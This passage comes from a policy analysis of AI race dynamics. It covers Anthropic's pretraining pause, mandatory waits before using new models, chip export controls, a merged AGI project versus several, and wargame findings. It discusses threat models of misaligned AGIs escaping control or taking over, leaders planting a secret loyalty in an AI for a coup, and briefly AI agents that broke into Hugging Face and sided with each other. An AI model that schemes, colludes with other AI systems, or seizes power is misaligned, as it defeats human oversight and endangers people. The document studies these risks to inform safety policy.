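Amodei calls six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic led its nearest American rival by three months, a six-week pause would use up nearly half of that lead. The same pause would use up 12% to 23% of a 6-to-12-month lead over Chinese models. So other American companies probably put more pressure on Anthropic not to pause than Chinese ones do.

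The actual setback may be smaller. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that Anthropic continued smaller research projects, which Amodei says will make up for some of the lost time. The company also kept releasing products. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches warns against attributing all of the rise to the essay, because some investment funds had to buy the shares that day. It still thinks the rise shows that investors did not see the delay as a serious setback.

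Tech Trenches also points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can check when pretraining begins. There is some indirect evidence of a delay. Anthropic mentioned one of more than a month in a document it filed in October, before selling its shares to the public, and a false statement there could have had legal consequences. Still, Anthropic decides for itself when its safety work is good enough to continue.

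Anthropic also says it used the time to move dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety, security and related work, according to UA.News, and that it was moving more than 100 other employees. It also says it fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Those repairs are a small example of a defence head start, because Anthropic made them before training a model that might exploit the flaws. But the number of repairs does not show how many serious flaws remain.

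### How much a short wait would slow research

Anthropic's 14-day wait applies to any new model that advances the frontier. During the wait, the company will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, but may use it for safety work. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work. This could matter a lot, because a better way of training models to follow instructions might make them both safer and more useful.

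Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. The table shows how much longer each generation would take for a company that normally builds a new leading model every 120 days and can make no progress while it waits.

| Wait | Time per generation | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 134 days | 12% |
| 60 days | 180 days | 50% |
| 90 days | 210 days | 75% |

In practice, researchers could keep working with the previous model, so the increases would be smaller. But the legal proposal would do more than Anthropic's own rule, and it would also bind competitors. A company that waited 90 days alone could lose first place before it was allowed to use its new model.

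### Outside evaluators and joint agreements

METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models is useful because it did not come from the company, and it shows that evaluators can learn important things outsiders would not otherwise know. But Zvi says neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators everything "employee-like access" suggests, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Closer competition makes that property more valuable, so it may make companies less willing to let people inspect their work.

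The White House accord is at an earlier stage. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic in December to set dates. The companies agreed to have an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring model safety by the end of 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have a board committee review their compliance by then. If they follow through, the accord could help them catch a dangerous AGI, but it does not limit how fast they build AGI.

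Agreeing on a slower pace would be harder. Amodei says that some forms of cooperation between companies are legally difficult without government support, probably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, add that companies want profits and that the White House does not want to lose its lead over China. They also report that OpenAI was putting off its stock market listing that year while it continued its safety work.

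Each extra developer might make agreement harder. If each had an independent 90% chance of accepting a limit, six developers would all accept it 53% of the time, and twelve would all accept it only 28% of the time. But developers influence one another, and the quick replies to Amodei suggest that once one or two leading companies support a limit, others may follow. Adding a project would then be less harmful than the example implies, as long as the new developer cares what the leaders think.

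Governments have been less enthusiastic. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back China's AI. The White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help one country warn the other about an escaped AGI, but it would not require either to build fewer AGIs.

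By early December, leaders at Google DeepMind and Microsoft had also called for limits, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits on frontier* (2026). The White House adviser David Sacks described Amodei's plan as regulatory capture, meaning the rules would serve the companies they are supposed to control. If he is right, the plan would probably keep some new projects out. That would be a drawback for anyone who wants more competitors, but it would also leave fewer groups to monitor.

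### Export controls on chips

Export controls are the closest real example of limiting the resources available to AI. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Amodei wants to keep these controls while seeking agreements with China. Quartz quotes him saying the United States should "absolutely not" sell chips to the Chinese Communist Party.

Because these controls restrict only some projects, they may not slow the field as a whole. If chipmakers sell American companies the chips they would have sold to China, the world's computing power for AI stays the same. American research could then speed up while Chinese research slowed down, and people would gain no time to prepare.

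It is hard to tell how much the controls have held China back. Epoch's average gap of seven months covers the period since 2023, when the controls were already in force, and its series has no earlier gap to compare. Chinese companies might also trail because they have less money or started later. The controls have not stopped them from building powerful systems. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber tests.

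A larger American lead over China may have little effect on the chance of a multipolar outcome. If the first two AGIs come from American companies, the lag between them does not depend on when China builds the third. If attacks take days or weeks, a Chinese AGI would be too late to defend itself whether it was four months behind or fourteen. But a larger lead gives American companies more time to pause. Amodei argues that they are far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions.

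The controls could still make a joint slowdown harder to negotiate. China has less reason to trust a proposed slowdown if the other side also wants to restrict its access to chips. It might respond by becoming more secretive or spending more on its own chip industry, and either could make a future AGI harder to catch.

Amodei's two main policies would also have opposite effects on the gap with China, because chip controls slow Chinese developers and a compulsory wait in the United States would slow American ones. If a 60- to 90-day wait delayed each new American model by its full length, and Chinese developers kept their pace, a seven-month gap would shrink to between four and five months after one generation. The wait would slow all the leading American companies about equally, so it could give people more time to prepare without making the lag between those companies much longer.

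## Judgments that weigh everything: one project or several

A government that disliked the race between AI companies could merge them into one project, or shut down all but the leader. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers the extreme version, in which the US government directly controls all American AGI development. If the project used most of the advanced chips, nobody else could train a leading model, even without a formal ban. The paper warns that a careless or insecure project could damage national security more than the present arrangement does.

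Merging projects is the opposite of adding them, so arguments about one are also relevant to the other. But a merger reduces the number of projects, not necessarily the number of AGIs. Arguments about mergers are mostly about which humans will control AGI, whereas Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask which AGIs will be left if humans lose control.

### What a merger would do to racing and security

Few people have tried to add up all the effects of merging Western AGI projects into one. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) weighs three of them: racing, information security and the concentration of power. Its best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, but it calls this very uncertain and says that nobody should be confident that a merger would do more good than harm either.

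A merger would end the race between American companies, but teams inside the project might still race each other, and regulators might be able to slow separate companies without merging them. A merger would also remove competitors' incentives to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling all the American chips could speed up the work and give the United States a larger lead, which it could later use to pause. But China might respond by merging its own projects or blockading Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips. A single project might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive. And if the government had justified the merger as a way to beat China, it might find it politically hard to pause when a pause was most needed.

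Forethought treats bureaucracy and lost innovation as possible drawbacks because they would shrink the American lead. For people who mainly fear that an AGI will escape human control, slower progress is a benefit, at least if China doesn't speed up.

The comparison also depends on whether we compare the two arrangements on the same date or at the same level of capability. If a merger brought AGI forward by a year, the single project would look more dangerous than separate companies on any given date, just because its AI was further ahead. It is fairer to compare them when each reaches AGI, and to count the lost year of preparation separately.

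The main security concern is theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because anyone who steals them can run the model. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the government. But it would attract more serious attacks, perhaps sooner, and a very large project would have more staff and buildings to protect. Forethought suspects that a merger would do more to keep weights from terrorists and small states than from China, which would have the skill and a stronger motive to steal them.

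Having several companies can make theft of model weights more likely, because a thief needs to succeed against only one of them. Suppose a thief has a 50% chance of stealing the weights from a single project, but only a 33% chance against each of three companies because it has to divide its effort. The chance that at least one company loses its weights is then about 70%. Forethought replies that the government could provide or require strong security at every company.

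Theft could also affect how many AGIs survive. A thief who copied a new AGI's weights might be only days behind the leader, close enough for the second AGI to defend itself. Having more projects is supposed to produce a similarly short lag, but theft would put the second AGI in the hands of the group most able to steal it.

### Concentrated power

Forethought opposes a merger mainly because it would give too much power to a few people. No other western company would have comparable AI, so fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. The merged project would be under little pressure to sell its best systems, and everyone else would fall further behind. It would also be closer to the government than any of several companies could be, if only because several companies would have to share access to one president.

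The worst result would be a coup. The project's leaders might give its AI a secret loyalty, so that it seemed to serve the public but would obey the leaders at a critical moment. Experts at a rival company might notice this, but a single project has no rivals.

Such a plot could also help a misaligned AGI take power itself. The plotters would have to rely on AI to carry out the coup, and they could not easily ask other people to monitor the AI, since those people might object to the plot.

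Power might also change leaders who began with good intentions. Most people behave well partly because they depend on others who can criticise or refuse to help them. The leaders of a project that could overrule everyone would lose that restraint, and the project would attract people who wanted power for its own sake. Three projects would be better than one in this respect, but they could still collude.

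*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrated nor widely shared access to AI is automatically safe. It says that anyone who predicts a catastrophe from concentration has to explain how influence would lead to harm and why the available ways of correcting it would fail. For example, a single project could let many companies adapt and sell its models, and the law could bar it from lobbying or buying media companies. Forethought answers that these limits would only be a matter of policy. A company that ignores its customers loses them to a competitor, but a single project could ignore its own rules if it became powerful enough.

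This conclusion depends on how likely an AI takeover is. The paper puts the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which it says is lower than many people's estimates. Suppose a merger would cut the chance of an AI takeover by a fifth, but raise the chance of a human takeover from 5% to 10% in worlds where no AI takes over. These numbers are invented, and the table treats both kinds of takeover as equally bad.

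| Chance of AI takeover without a merger | Either takeover, several projects | Either takeover, one project |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 30% | 33.5% | 31.6% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 46.0% |

The merger is safer if the chance of an AI takeover is above about 22%. Forethought doubts that a merger would reduce that chance much, because it expects China to speed up in response. But it has not modelled how the two dangers trade off.

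It lists this trade-off as one of seven ways its guess could be wrong. Separate companies might be impossible to secure, or regulators might fail to control the race between them. China might be unable to keep up with a merged American project. Somebody might design a single project that shared its AI widely and made a coup very difficult. A good single project might be easier to achieve than a good set of separate ones. A merger might be inevitable, in which case people should concentrate on running it well.

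### More projects take more gambles

Readers of the note raised an objection that the note mostly leaves out. Every project that builds an AGI is gambling that the AGI will be aligned, and one misaligned AGI may do more harm than an aligned one can prevent, since killing people tends to be easier than protecting them. An aligned AGI built three months before a misaligned one might not be able to stop it. On this view, people should take this gamble as few times as possible, and use the first aligned AGI to improve the odds before taking it again.

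The authors replied that one responsible project could change what all the others do. It might share a reliable way to align AGI, produce strong evidence that ordinary training leads to power-seeking, or show that safe development can be profitable. The critic put the chance that each of these would make a meaningful difference, if it happened, at about 75%, 30% and 20% respectively, but doubted that companies would hand valuable methods to their competitors. Since then, OpenAI has followed Anthropic in promising to give outside evaluators access. This modestly supports the authors' view, though a company gives up less by granting access than by sharing its methods.

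The two sides would disagree about a choice between five projects, two of which would build aligned AGIs, and a single project with a 40% chance of building an aligned AGI.

| If several AGIs exist | Chance of safety with five projects | Chance of safety with one |
|---|---|---|
| One misaligned AGI is enough to cause a catastrophe | 0% | 40% |
| Aligned AGIs can protect people from the others | 100% | 40% |

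One of the authors expected to prefer the five projects, at least in most of the cases worth worrying about. But he thought this could easily reverse once AI was superhuman and could design weapons that could end the world. If so, having several projects helps most while their AI is too weak to cause a catastrophe, and becomes most dangerous at the stage when the AGIs in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's models would appear.

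The choice is also not just between one project and many. Suppose each project has a 20% chance of falling under the control of people who would use it to seize power, and that any honest project could stop them. Suppose each also has a 5% chance of building a misaligned AGI, and that one such AGI is enough for a catastrophe. If all these chances are independent, the risks are:

| Projects | No honest project left | At least one misaligned AGI | Either |
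|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 24% |
| 2 | 4% | 10% | 13% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 14% | 15% |
| 6 | 0.006% | 26% | 26% |

With these numbers, two projects are safest. Adding a second project removes most of the risk of a coup, while each further project adds almost as much risk of misalignment as the one before. The same author later wrote that two projects were probably better than one, and probably better than six. Shared methods or collusion between the projects would change these figures.

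Six American companies signed the White House accord in 2026, so even someone who fully accepts Forethought's case against a merger has little reason to want a seventh. That case supports keeping more than one project, which is much weaker than the claim that governments should add more.

### Improving whichever arrangement exists

Forethought would rather improve either arrangement, a single project or several, than push for or against a merger, because it thinks good and bad versions of each differ far more than the two arrangements do. For example, suppose people end up safe 80% of the time with a well-run single project and 40% with a badly run one, compared with 78% and 46% for separate projects. If good and bad versions are equally likely, the average is 60% for a single project and 62% for separate ones. Choosing separate projects then gains only two percentage points, while raising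 the chance of a good version from 50% to 70% gains six to eight.

Some improvements, such as better security and ways to detect secret loyalties, would help whether there is one project or several. Others suit only one of these cases. A single project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share models slightly weaker than its best with private companies that would adapt and sell them. Separate companies might need permission from a central body before they trained a much more capable AI. The critic would call that centralisation too, because one body would decide who could train what, but Forethought uses the word only for a single project that does all the training. A permit system could reduce the number of gambles while leaving several companies in place to watch each other.

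Another of its proposals would limit how far ahead the leader can get. The leader would have to sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with less than a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one. Effective computing power counts better methods as well as more chips. If it grew tenfold a year, rivals would never be much more than a year behind.

That could prevent a lasting monopoly, but it would not protect a second AGI from an attack that took only weeks. A stricter rule could shorten the lag enough, but only by giving an almost equally dangerous model to more groups. Their AGIs would also share a design, so they would probably have the same weaknesses.

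### Threats and agreements between states

A national project might provoke other countries. The threats of sabotage or attack that Dan Hendrycks and others propose as a deterrent work better against one project than against many. If each attack has an independent 70% chance of success, a rival that attacks six projects has only a 12% chance of stopping them all. This weakens the deterrent, but it also makes a surprise attack less tempting.

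*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents two views of what makes such a contest dangerous. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which states are unsure how far their rivals have got, so she argues that a fast, open race might be more stable than a slow, secretive one. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the problem, because it leads companies and countries to neglect safety. The editors point out that competition may also make openness less likely. If Kreps is right, secrecy between projects is more dangerous than Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assumed.

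In the same collection, Karl Mueller describes three ways to avert attacks on AGI projects. A state can make its project harder to damage, threaten to retaliate, or give rivals a reason not to attack, such as shared technology. Retaliation is a weak deterrent against sabotage, since the victim may not know whom to punish. Mueller also stresses that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AGI, so a false belief can start a war.

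James Fearon, whose work on the causes of war underlies the bargaining models, doubts that AGI would let a state safely disarm a nuclear-armed opponent. Nobody could test such an attack in advance, and the defender could use decoys or deliver its weapons in other ways. If he is right, a national AGI project is less likely to give its owner control of the world than many people hope or fear. However, his argument applies to states that use AGI. An AGI acting for itself has no cities to lose and might not fear nuclear retaliation.

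Fearon worries more that AGI would help small groups build biological or chemical weapons. That is a reason to limit the number of groups with access to it, even if no single group could take over the world.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Members would enforce standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, that make military AI easy to tell apart from civilian AI. Companies would have a reason to join, because outsiders could lose access to valuable markets. The standards might make states less suspicious of each other, but they would not prevent a civilian AGI from seeking power.

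A joint international project would go further, because its members would have less reason to attack a project they partly controlled. It could also build several AGIs at once on separate computers, aiming for a multipolar outcome without a race between developers. But one project would probably train its AGIs in similar ways, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face showed how readily such systems can side with each other. The project would also concentrate human power even more than a national one, unless its members could stop each other from misusing it.

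### What players do in a simulated race

Role-playing games can show how several decision-makers might react to one another. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw lessons from 43 games of Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Outside conferences, a game usually had 8 to 12 players. Two teams represented governments, usually the United States and China, and two represented technology companies. Each turn, the teams chose their policies and divided up their research effort, often in secret, and a facilitator decided what happened.

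| What happened | How often |
|---|---|
| Several teams built the most advanced AI on the final turn | Often |
| A team that was behind attacked to stop the leader | In quite a few games |
| Somebody broke an agreement to slow down or build the AI jointly | Usually, in the few games with an agreement |
| A team delayed using its AI because of an immediate safety concern | Never |

The first row is weak evidence that a multipolar outcome is likely. Each turn represented two years, so teams that finished on the same turn could have been many months apart. The facilitator could also announce a breakthrough that every team could use. The game cannot show whether a second AGI would arrive within days or weeks of the first, which is what matters in the timing model.

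The game also can't settle whether more projects mean more danger, because its rules assume that they do. Each team that built the most advanced AI rolled dice to find out whether its AI was safe, and a single unsafe one meant a bad ending for everyone. If each AI had an 80% chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending would fall from 80% with one team to 51% with three. The rules didn't let an aligned AGI protect people from a misaligned one.

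The last row is more informative. In almost every game, the facilitator offered players the choice to delay, and many already knew about the dangers of AI, but they still went ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic were more cautious at times in 2026, but neither was one step from winning. Players also had nothing real to lose. Games in which the players paused earlier, before anyone could build AGI, often ended better, though the facilitators thought this might be less realistic.

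Gruetzemacher and colleagues differ from Forethought on mergers. In their experience of the games, government control of the companies gave the best chance of a good ending, especially alongside an international agreement. But few games had both government control and an agreement, and the players in those games may have been unusually cooperative. Every game also began with several teams, so there was no comparison with a project that was alone from the start.

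The games may also understate the danger of concentrated power. The facilitators list 12 recurring patterns, and a coup by a project's own leaders is not among them. Players often resisted the idea that one company could become rich enough to control the future. The facilitators thought this might reflect a lack of imagination, since the East India Company once dominated much of the trade and politics of its region.

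Theft, however, was among the most common events in all the games. Teams that had done everything else well sometimes found near the end that a rival had stolen their work. This supports the worry about information security, though the rules gave every team the means to hack the others.

The three facilitators helped to design the game, judged the players' moves and wrote the paper, so the same assumptions could have shaped the game, the rulings and the paper. They had filled in reports for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players were young, well-educated people in Europe and North America, and those who played Chinese leaders were often guessing. Such games are useful for finding moves that planners might overlook, such as an attack by whoever is losing, but they are a poor guide to how often those moves would happen.

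### What a survey would have to ask

Expert surveys and forecasts can include more people than a game, but experts may be wrong about AI too. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that experts and professional forecasters in a 2022 tournament underestimated how fast AI would improve. Those questions had measurable answers within a few years, whereas nobody has a track record of predicting how contests between AGIs would turn out.

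A useful survey would ask about overall safety, without asking experts to assume that a power-seeking AGI exists. The organisers could tell a randomly chosen half of the experts that governments will pay for three new projects, tell the other half that governments will not, and ask everyone how likely people are to be safe in 2050. They should also ask how likely an AI takeover is and whether an aligned AGI could protect people from a misaligned one, because much of the disagreement about mergers comes from those two questions.

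Even a careful survey might miss an effect large enough to matter. In the earlier worked example, adopting the measure changed overall safety by about three percentage points. If the experts' answers had a standard deviation of 20 points, the survey would need about 700 experts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. Asking each expert about both cases would require fewer experts, but they might adjust their second answer to fit their existing opinion about competition.
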